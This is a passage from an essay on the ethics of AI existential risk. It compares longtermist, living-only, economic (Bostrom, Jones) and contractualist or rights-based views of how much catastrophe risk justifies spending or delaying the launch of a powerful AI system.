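With that many lives at stake, the longtermist argument supports the spending Shulman and Thornley recommend, but it also supports extreme sacrifices by people today for tiny further reductions in risk. They call this problem overshoot. A government that followed the argument might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents live permanently apart from everyone else, ready to restart civilisation. It would pay for this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would vote such a government out, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that democracies cannot use the argument to set policy.

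Ord, whose risk estimates they borrow, denies that longtermism leads there. People who believe that everyone matters equally regardless of race or birthplace don't usually conclude that they must make unlimited sacrifices for strangers, and he sees no reason to treat equality across time differently. A longtermist can also accept limits on what anyone may force others to endure. And extinction might be especially bad for reasons other than the number of future lives, such as a duty not to break a chain of some 10,000 generations. Ord's own proposal in *The Precipice* is modest. The world was spending less than 0.001% of its income on existential risk, and he suggested multiplying that by at least 100, with 1% of income as a possible longer-term target.

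Ord is right that longtermists need not call for excessive spending, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that some longtermists reject the premise about vast numbers of extra lives. But Ord's reasons are less useful to a finance ministry, which can use cost-benefit analysis to work out how much risk reduction to demand for each billion dollars but cannot get that figure from a duty to past generations.

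Longtermist philosophers have been cautious about how far the argument extends. Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism only at today's low level of spending on long-term projects, and are unsure whether it would hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best ones. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form is more plausible.

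Shulman and Thornley also think that governments would gain little extra safety by spending more than a cost-benefit test justifies. The best work on AI and pandemics already passes that test, and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. In their example, the risk from engineered pathogens is 1% and two programmes would each halve it, so the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter of a point.

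Shulman and Thornley use the term *pure longtermist goods* for things that barely benefit people alive now but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. A refuge would save few of today's people, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley would still let governments fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral conviction. If Americans would give $5 a year each, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. The US Justice Department set a precedent by counting what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

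Some people do not class AI safety as a purely longtermist good, because they expect it to save lives soon. Its priority relative to other causes can still depend on longtermism. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. With a fixed budget, a longtermist would probably move money from preventing nuclear war to reducing risks from AI and pandemics, and someone who counts only living people would have less reason to do so.

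### Doubts about the size of the future

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that extra happy lives make the world better, but disputes calculations of how much reducing existential risk is worth.

His first complaint is that longtermists describe enormous risk reductions as tiny. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point refers to the chance of extinction at any time over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 10<sup>-8</sup> chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. People today may be able to lower the risk in their own century, but they have much less influence over the risk ten thousand centuries from now.

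Thorstad's second objection is that longtermists ignore background risk. If humanity avoids an AI catastrophe, it still faces every other danger, in this century and all later ones. At a constant 20% risk per century, it can expect to last only about four more centuries. The restricted estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> lives then shrinks to 4 × 10<sup>10</sup>, or to 10<sup>12</sup> if the risk is 1% per century. Thorstad applies both corrections to an earlier estimate of the value of biosecurity spending. Assuming a 20% background risk and a programme that lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost of saving a year of life in one version rises from between $18 and $50 to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with his figure of about $100 for the best global health charities.

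The last complaint is that longtermists often assume humanity will fill whatever space it has, although birth rates are falling almost everywhere. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. At that rate, at most 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no risk of extinction.

None of these corrections is certain. Background risk matters much less if humanity will be safe for a very long time after a brief dangerous period. Thorstad mostly sets that hypothesis aside in this paper. His population argument also leaves out digital minds. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* cites an estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> future people, which a longtermist could reduce by many orders of magnitude and still have an astronomical number left. But the longtermist argument would then depend on small chances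 of vast populations, a kind of gamble that Greaves and MacAskill admit many people refuse.

### Alignment against malaria nets

Passing a cost-benefit test is easier than being the best use of money. Shulman and Thornley's threshold is $7 million per life, a sum that would save about 1,750 people if spent on malaria nets. The threshold suits their purpose of comparing catastrophe prevention with other ways the American government saves lives, such as regulating transport. A donor who can spend money anywhere needs a stricter test. If the package prevents five million deaths worldwide, it costs $80,000 per life, or $16,000 with their best guess of a 0.5-point reduction.

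Taken alone, AI safety work has a value that depends heavily on whose lives are counted. The table keeps Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that spending $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and changes only the number of lives at stake.

| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today, if the catastrophe kills them all | 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 0.008 |
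| Future people, if fertility settles at 1.66 | up to 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> | up to 0.03 |
| Future people on Earth, with 20% risk per century | 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 0.04 |
| Future people on Earth, with 1% risk per century | 10<sup>12</sup> | 1 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate | 10<sup>14</sup> | 100 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 trillion |
| *Malaria nets, for comparison* | | 0.025 |

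If only living people count, bed nets do about three times as much good as alignment research for the same money. Thorstad's corrections lower the longtermist estimate of alignment's value to roughly that of bed nets, so on his more pessimistic assumptions even a longtermist has no clear reason to prefer alignment.

The first row uses a probability of 0.1%, which Greaves and MacAskill deliberately set low. They report that experts tend to put the chance of existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at between 1% and 10%. At 1%, the first row becomes 0.08, and alignment beats nets by three to one even if only living people count. A donor who counts only living people could therefore rank the two either way, depending on how likely takeover is.

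The value of safety research to living people depends as much on how far extra work reduces the risk of extinction as on how high that risk is. *No, longtermism is not redundant* objects to the idea that a high risk is enough to make alignment a priority for everyone, because an extra dollar or hour must also reduce the risk by enough to compete with the alternatives. Its author had seen no compelling estimate in which alignment, judged only by its near-term benefits, matched either the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives, or work against factory farming.

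The published figures support this objection. Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety, and suppose that the first $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. That is about 800 times the effect in Jones's baseline, where the first $1 billion removes about one part in 80,000 of the risk, taking US GDP as $28 trillion. Some of the gap is understandable, because Jones designed his curve for spending on the scale of a national economy, while Greaves and MacAskill had in mind a small, neglected field with easy gains still available. But a donor has to choose one of these figures or something in between, and that choice can change the estimated value of safety research more than the choice to count or ignore future people.

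### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The other obvious competitor is work on harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Critics also charge that concern about extinction makes these harms worse by taking attention away from them. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a well-known example, a 2023 *Nature* editorial with the message "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

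In their AlgorithmWatch paper, Michele Loi, Müller and Spielkamp make the charge in terms of money and political access. They accept that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory inform each other, but think this fails once one side treats extinction as categorically more important. They point out that a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is evidence of access, but it does not establish that Heinrich or his colleagues neglected anything as a result.

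In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on the public in three experiments during 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

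Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably lower their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it raised their rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The result that best supported the distraction argument came from the second experiment, where participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment, where people in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

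This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that frightening headlines make people worry less about other problems. But someone can rate every problem as very worrying, so the ratings don't show how people would divide a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

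Those institutions had a mixed record in 2023. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. A real test would compare such decisions with what the same bodies would have done if extinction had not been in the news.

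Campaigners against catastrophic risk may have reasons to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. The paper argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths.

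## How much risk each moral view accepts

A developer or government with a powerful AI system ready for release must decide how much danger to tolerate and how long to keep working on safety first. This is a different decision from that of a donor ranking two good causes, such as malaria nets and alignment research. People who count only the living and people who count all future generations can both want safety research and still disagree by decades about when there has been enough of it to release the system.

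### Launching now or never

Bostrom (2026) works out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when to launch superintelligence if only people alive today matter. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Most people alive today will die of ageing or disease within decades. Superintelligence might cure both, but it might instead kill everyone at once.

His simplest model allows two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. People face a constant yearly chance of death, which is m<sub>0</sub> without superintelligence and a lower m<sub>1</sub> after a successful launch. Life expectancy is one divided by this chance, so a chance of 1/40 gives 40 more years. The quality of a year of life is q<sub>0</sub> before launch and q<sub>1</sub> after it, and x is the probability that the launch kills everyone.

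1. Never launching gives each person q<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>0</sub> years in expectation, adjusted for quality.
2. Launching gives q<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>1</sub> with probability 1 − x, and nothing with probability x.
3. Launching is therefore better if (1 − x) × q<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>1</sub> is greater than q<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>0</sub>.
4. Solving for x gives the condition x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>)/(q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>).

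Bostrom puts the average remaining life today at 40 years. He assumes that after a successful launch everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If life is no better than it is now, the highest acceptable risk of killing everyone is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 140.

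The limit is so high because it is based on a life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch. If success raised life expectancy only to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those years were also twice as good, it would be about 67%. Someone who counts only the living therefore has to forecast medical progress to name an acceptable risk.

### How long to wait

A developer can usually delay while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom adds this option by assuming that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe, but some people die in the meantime who would have lived to benefit. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

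p* = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

Here r is the rate of safety progress, which is about 0.105 if researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year. With the 1,400-year assumption, p* is about 19%. If the initial risk is below 19%, developers should launch the system at once, and if it is 20%, they should wait about eight months.

The table applies the formula to a system that starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

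| Remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. At 1% a year, waiting adds too little safety to justify the deaths that occur during the delay, and at 90% a year, researchers finish most of the work quickly.

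Discounting the future usually lengthens the best delay. Someone who discounts at 3% a year gives little weight to the later centuries of a very long life, but still cares a great deal about dying soon. With 10% yearly progress, this discounting raises the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after launch would be twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, the best delay would still be 3.6 years, because people would care almost entirely about their chance of reaching that life, and a short delay improves that chance.

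Bostrom also considers safety progress that changes speed, and expects it to go fastest just after developers have a finished system, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. He advises developing the system quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it widely. In another version, researchers test the system repeatedly during the pause. Developers launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, so safety tests are valuable even to someone who gives no weight to future people.

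Bostrom's models probably overestimate how many people would die during a short delay. They assume a constant 1/40 chance of death per year, which means that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population. With the lower death rate, the best delays would be longer than those in the table.

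People alive today also have conflicting interests. Bostrom thinks those who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He also thinks that giving priority to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. The best date would be later on the view that a life of about seventy years is already complete and further years add little, since young people would then be risking a normal lifespan for a small gain. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it reflects the frailty of old age today, which he supposes superintelligence would cure.

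### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) worked out how much delay would lose if all possible future lives count. If ten billion people could live around each star in our galactic supercluster, every second of delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives.

He nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would lose no more than about 1% of the time available. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save 1% of everything, so it is worth a delay of over ten million years.

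The same paper said that someone who counts only existing people would have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age first. The 2026 paper does that calculation in detail and leaves the longtermist one for later work, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

The ten-million-year figure leaves out other dangers during the wait. Suppose these have a 3% chance of destroying humanity each century, which is Ord's figure for engineered pandemics alone, and that a successful superintelligence would remove them. A longtermist who wants the best chance of a long future should then launch when the risk from AI falls to h/(h + r), where h is the yearly risk from everything else and r is the yearly rate of safety progress. If r is 10%, that is about 0.3%. Someone who counts only the living, and expects 1,400-year lives, would launch when the risk from AI is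 19%.

### Trading extinction risk for wealth

Before estimating how much to spend on safety, Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), society chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption, because ten is the ratio of the 10% gain to the 1% risk. Americans today value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption.

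As people get richer, they value extra goods less and staying alive more, so the value of a year of life rises from six towards ten. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to them, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma).

If γ is 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The value of a year then reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, over which the 1% yearly risk adds up to a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit however much consumption grows, and society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%. In a 2025 talk, Jones gave the risk in the last two cases as "2% or less", but his earlier calculations support that figure only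 when γ is 3.

These results are sensitive to the yearly risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is five, already below six, so society should never switch the AI on, even with log utility.

Jones then considers a single decision to adopt AI or reject it permanently, with all the risk coming at the start. If γ is 3 and AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, the highest acceptable risk is 1.9%. Infinite wealth would raise it only to 2.6%, because of the ceiling on welfare. If AI raises growth to 10% and also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 26.5%, because the ceiling applies to welfare in each year and people can still gain by living longer.

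*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024), a guide to Jones's paper for non-economists, explains why the figure is close to 25%. Suppose people discount their own future at 1% a year. With a 1% yearly chance of death, the rest of a life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 good years. With a 0.5% chance, it is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 50/67, or about 25%. This calculation is Bostrom's go/no-go condition with discounting added. Without discounting, the highest acceptable risk would be 50%.

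Houlden also questions the assumption in Jones's first model that growth stops when society switches off the AI. If ordinary growth of 2% a year continues instead, people have less reason to gamble on AI because they would get richer anyway. In the case that changed most, this shortened the best period for running the AI from 37 years to 15.

Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, and γ is 3, discounting the future less cuts the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it above 90%, because all later generations would live longer. This result is compatible with Bostrom's argument for patience because Jones's society can only adopt AI now or reject it for good, and rejecting it deprives every future generation of longer lives.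 A longtermist who can wait for a safer system would still get nearly all of that benefit, and so has little reason to accept a 90% risk.

The people who build AI may also choose a different γ from everyone else. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones warns that entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person.

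### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Many people want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue, and an estimate of their own life expectancy leaves this out. Bostrom thinks love of family roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may want to delay for her grandchildren's sake while they may want to hurry for hers. His argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the analysis leaves out his concern for future generations. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he offers no survey. Even a modest concern for posterity makes a large difference. If a system's risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 5% a year, the best launch date for people alive today is about nine years away, when the risk is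 32%, and gives them a life expectancy of 774 years. If they would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for later generations, they could wait almost 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall to 16%.

Bostrom replied to critics online that he does not endorse the living-only standpoint all things considered. He treats it as one part of a fuller moral view and thinks philosophers can usefully examine that part on its own. He also argued that governments come closer to this standpoint than to longtermism, since they spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. These are fair reasons to do the calculation, but they also imply that someone with a fuller moral view should not adopt the resulting limits unchanged.

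Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the share of humanity that dies. A gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years then scores the same as deliberately killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live that long. Most people would find the killing monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it to the gamble, because it guarantees survivors who could have descendants.

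Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He added that killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, even if the expected outcomes are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. But his model doesn't include the distinction between killing and allowing progress, and someone who accepts that distinction can ask whether launching a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone is also wrong, whatever it does for life expectancy. Jones acknowledges that his own model also treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of people. He says treating extinction as worse could lead to lower limits on risk.

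Critics also pointed out that the calculation assumes nothing worse than death. A failed launch might leave people alive in permanent servitude, which would lower the acceptable risk. Others argued that medicine might greatly extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a much longer wait. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would carry no more risk of death than a delay of less than ten years does now. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

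Häggström worries most about how people in power will use Bostrom's paper. He fears that it will encourage Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to race ahead, and he calls Bostrom's statement that he is considering only existing people a "deniability clause". Bostrom says that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself, but he lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire and only briefly discusses how a campaign might help. Readers who want to move fast will therefore find many passages to quote in support.

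### A system with a 5% chance of catastrophe

Suppose a finished system has an estimated 5% chance of killing everyone if its developer deploys it today, and researchers can remove 10% of the remaining risk each year. The table shows what different people would do if they accepted these figures. The two rows based on Jones's model use a γ of 3 and allow only adoption or permanent rejection.

| Whose interests count | What they expect from successful AI | Highest acceptable risk | Decision |
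|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | Lives of 1,400 years | 19% | Deploy |
| People alive today | Lives of 60 years | 6% | Deploy, narrowly |
| Jones's society | Faster growth only | 1.9% | Reject |
| Jones's society | Faster growth and half the death rate | 26.5% | Deploy |
| All future people | An end to other dangers, which total 3% per century | 0.3% | Wait 27 years |
| All future people | The same long future, with no other dangers | About one in 100 million | Wait about 150 years |

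For someone who counts only the living, whether to delay AI depends mainly on whether it will extend lives and how quickly safety improves. A 5% risk to eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths. If a year of research removed 10% of that risk, it would prevent 40 million of those deaths, but about 62 million people would die of other causes during the year. If AI could have saved most of those 62 million, more people would die from waiting than would be saved by it. If the research removed 20% of the risk instead, waiting would prevent 80 million expected deaths, and the developer should wait.

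A longtermist would wait in either case, and how long depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime. The 27-year figure also assumes that researchers keep removing a tenth of the risk every year for decades. If they can't get the risk below 1%, a longtermist has to choose between launching at that level and continuing to wait despite the other dangers.

The longtermist also needs much better measurements of risk. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, the tests can identify terrible systems but usually cannot tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Tests like these could not show that a system's risk had fallen from 5% to 0.3%.

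A sceptic would dispute the 5%. If the real figure is 0.1%, even a longtermist who expects a 3% risk per century from other dangers should deploy at once. But someone who doubts that AI will become powerful enough to take over should also doubt that it will let people live for 1,400 years. On that view, the system is an ordinary product with ordinary risks, and these calculations don't help much in deciding whether to release it.

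People who hold a rights-based view could accept every figure in the table and still not know whether deployment was permissible. They would also need to know whether the people exposed to the 5% risk had agreed to it.

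## What rights-based ethics asks of alignment

On a rights-based view, whether a dangerous launch is acceptable depends on whether the developer could justify it to each person it endangers. The total number of expected deaths does not settle this, because no single person suffers the total. Contractualists have developed this idea in the most detail. T. M. Scanlon, the best known contractualist, holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules for general conduct that nobody could reasonably reject.

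### Comparing complaints one by one

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, explains the method with a runaway train. An unconscious man is lying on the track, and a bystander can pull a lever to stop the train, which will make every passenger slightly late. With enough passengers, the total inconvenience might outweigh one death, yet it seems wrong to let the man die however many people are on board. Contractualists explain this by refusing to add the delays together. They measure the strength of a complaint by how much of one person's well-being is at stake, and no passenger has nearly as much at stake as the man.

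Applied strictly, the method has awkward results, such as favouring one person who faces death over ten who face paralysis of all four limbs. Some philosophers therefore let complaints add up when they are serious enough to be "relevant" to the strongest complaint on the other side. On a test Curran draws from the work of Alex Voorhoeve, a smaller complaint is relevant only if the person who has it could permissibly refuse to bear that loss to spare the other person the larger one. You may refuse to give up the use of your limbs to save a stranger's life, but you may not refuse to put up with a sore throat.

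Risk complicates this, because a complaint can be judged by a person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by who is in fact harmed (*ex post*). Suppose a government gives ten million people a vaccine that kills one person in a million. Each person has only a tiny complaint *ex ante*, about a tiny risk, but about ten people will die, and each of them has a complaint about death *ex post*. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer finds it unhelpful to frame the debate as a choice between prospects and outcomes. Curran argues that the longtermist case fails on both views.

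### Why the longtermist sum fails

In Curran's main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without treatment, or he can fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal AI catastrophe, and funding the research would halve that chance. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, and the treatment saves ten.

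Judged ex ante, each patient stands to have their life saved, while each citizen's risk falls by one in two million. Each patient therefore has a stronger claim than any single citizen. The citizens' claims cannot be added together to outweigh a patient's, because risks that small are not relevant when a life is at stake. For the same reason, you must cross the road to help a choking child even though there is a very small chance that a car will kill you.

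Curran argues that the ex post view also favors the patients, because an AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or no one. If each citizen ran a separate risk, about 100 would die without Arthur's donation to the research and about 50 with it, so he could tell the patients that he had let them die to save a larger number of others. But because the risk is shared, Arthur is almost certain that his donation will save nobody. Curran therefore counts 100 million complaints about death, each discounted to one two-millionth of its full strength.

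One objection is that Curran discounts complaints too early. If we first ask whether a complaint about death is relevant and only then discount it, the citizens' complaints can add up and outweigh the patients'. She replies with the example of a new flight path that would save many passengers time but expose the one inhabitant of a remote island to a minute risk from falling aircraft. Under the objection's method, no amount of convenience could justify the route, because convenience is never relevant to death.

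The longtermist argument has the same structure as Arthur's second option. We have so little control over the distant future that we can usually improve each future person's prospects only slightly. Greaves and MacAskill multiply that small improvement by 10<sup>24</sup> people, but a contractualist considers each person's complaint separately, and each is very weak. Curran grants that future people have the same claims to help as anyone else, so her objection differs from the present-generation objection. She makes an exception for the few measures that are very likely to affect the future, such as leaving money in trust, and says that people who will be very badly off might have stronger claims.

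Her argument also applies beyond longtermism. The 100 million citizens are alive now, so it counts equally against funding alignment research for the sake of living people. Curran notes that it might also rule out much ordinary protection against natural disasters, and that some readers will reject contractualism for this reason. She thinks a plausible moral theory should have us save the man on the track and also let us attend to catastrophic risks, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

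### A 1% risk to everyone alive

Contractualists dismiss the citizens' complaints because the change in each person's risk is so small. A developer whose system has a 1% chance of killing everyone changes each person's risk far more. The table gives the expected loss to one person who would otherwise live another 40 years.

| Decision | Difference to that person's risk of death | Expected loss of life |
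|---|---|---|
| Arthur refuses to treat a patient | Nearly 100 percentage points | Nearly 40 years |
| A developer launches a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone | 1 point | 5 months |
| A government rejects Shulman and Thornley's package | 0.055 points | 8 days |
| A donor withholds $1 billion from AI safety, on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate | 0.001 points | 3.5 hours |
| Arthur refuses to fund the AI research | 0.00005 points | 10 minutes |

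The complaint against the developer is 20,000 times as strong as a citizen's complaint against Arthur. It also seems to pass the test of relevance. If one crossing in a hundred were fatal, most people would call you brave for running to the choking child, and few would say you had to. Contractualists who allow relevant complaints to be added together could then sum this one across eight billion people.

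Strict contractualists cannot add up losses across people, but they may not need to. They compare one person's loss of five months with the strongest complaint any individual has about waiting. If the system would bring better software or higher incomes, hardly anyone could complain as strongly about a year's delay. But if it would cure fatal diseases, a patient with six months to live might lose decades of life to the delay, and her complaint would be much stronger. To give priority to avoiding the 1% risk even then, a contractualist would have to add that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Many rights theorists accept this principle, which explains why a surgeon may not kill one person for organs that would save three. It applies here because the patient is asking to be rescued, while everyone else is asking the developer not to endanger them.

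Curran's treatment of shared risks implies, strangely, that a launch that might end humanity is easier to justify than one that could not, even when expected deaths are equal. If a launch exposed eight billion people to separate 1% risks of death, about 80 million would die, and each of them would have a full complaint. If everyone instead shared a single 1% risk, each person's complaint would be only a hundredth as strong. Anyone who finds this result backwards has a reason to judge such risks ex ante, which makes the two launches equally bad, or to count extinction as a further wrong.

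### Exposure without consent

Many people would object to the developer's 1% risk simply because nobody asked them, without comparing complaints. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was about to release GPT-5 having asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

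Häggström admits that nobody has reliable probabilities for the risk of releasing a particular model. He puts the overall danger from AI well into double-digit percentages, and argues that developers should have to show that a system poses little risk before deploying it. He has some sympathy for longtermism but, much like Scott Alexander, now considers it "an impractical detour" in arguing for action on AI.

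People can object to a risk imposed on them even if it never leads to harm. GPT-5 did not kill anyone's family, for example, but people could still object if releasing it risked doing so. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) describes a man who plays Russian roulette on someone asleep. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out, but most people would still say that the man violated the sleeper's rights. No amount of enjoyment could justify what he did, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him.

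### The paralysis objection

If people have an unqualified right that others not expose them to risk, almost everything is forbidden. Smith's example is making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder concludes that such a right would drastically restrict everyone's freedom, but that a rights-based ethics still cannot treat imposed risks as insignificant.

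Smith raises two objections to the obvious repair, which is to give people a right only against risks above a certain size. First, with a threshold of one in 500,000, a sleeper would have no right against a man picking one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of them loaded with a single bullet, and firing it at the sleeper's head. The risk is one in 600,000, but the act still seems monstrous. Second, a threshold can exclude risks that are small for each person but large for the group. Dumping poison in a pond may expose one neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand risk, while dumping it in a river exposes a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each. Poisoning the river is far more likely to harm somebody, but a threshold between those two figures would protect only the neighbour.

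Small risks from AI also add up when they are repeated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because after 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. A threshold would therefore have to cover the whole industry, and rival companies would have to divide the allowed risk among themselves.

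These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can draw an exact line. They matter much less for a system with a 1% risk, which is millions of times more dangerous than a toaster and close in risk to the taxi driver's jump.

David McCarthy replies instead that every imposed risk infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can justify the infringement, as when someone takes a stranger's medicine to save their own life. Smith objects that rights count for very little if a wish for toast can outweigh them. McCarthy adds that the man with the revolver intends to impose a risk and the person making toast does not. But if the man's toaster were broken and someone promised him a slice for playing roulette on the sleeper, he would want only the toast and would be hardly less guilty. A developer who wants only to sell a useful product is no more excused by that aim. Smith instead judges a risk by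 how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for harm to result, as well as by its probability.

In *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm argues that a duty to compensate people for the risks they bear also has serious practical problems. Compensation would be useless after extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

Sven Ove Hansson's proposal in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* is more promising. He begins with a right not to be exposed to risk, but allows it to be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic might qualify, because most people who could be run over also depend on deliveries, buses and ambulances. An AI launch would qualify only if its benefits reached each person it endangered, so a large average gain would not be enough. Bostrom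 thinks the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch. Under Hansson's condition, the developer could defend an early launch on this ground only if those people would actually receive the resulting treatments.

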